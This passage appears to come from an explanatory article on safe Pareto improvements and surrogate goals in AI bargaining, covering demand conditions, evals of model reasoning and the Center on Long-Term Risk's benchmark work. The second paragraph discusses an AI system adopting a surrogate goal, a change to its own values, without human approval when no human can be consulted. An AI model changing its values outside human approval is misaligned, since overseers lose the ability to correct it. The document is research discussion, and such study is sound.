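Participation independence, the requirement that an agent demand no more because the other side takes part, doesn't fully solve this problem. An agent dividing 10 units might raise its demand from 5 to 6 because it expects most others to renegotiate. Demanding 6 from everybody satisfies the requirement, but when the agent faces one that won't renegotiate, both get nothing. DiGiovanni has proposed a stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, under which an agent makes the demand it would have made had it known that the other would not take part. It is not yet known whether agents need to meet this stricter condition. If they do, adopting surrogate goals before making demands becomes more important.

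People might also rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, developers could forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult a human. According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but earlier systems, or the people directing them, might make hasty commitments that prevent this.

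In April 2026, DiGiovanni's impression from using current AI models for research was that they were "mostly poor" at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of background material, although they could help with some tasks. The agenda proposes testing whether models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, overlook such improvements where they would clearly help, or misunderstand what they are. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives guidance on running such tests and on what should count as a clear failure.

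By summer 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had begun testing whether models would make commitments of this kind and was building a benchmark of how well they understand the subject. Its *Summer Update 2026* gives no scores and says a shortage of researchers was slowing the work. The earlier experiments with surrogate goals showed that a model could follow a procedure people had designed for it, but didn't test whether a model would think of adopting a surrogate goal itself, or would do so before it made any demands.
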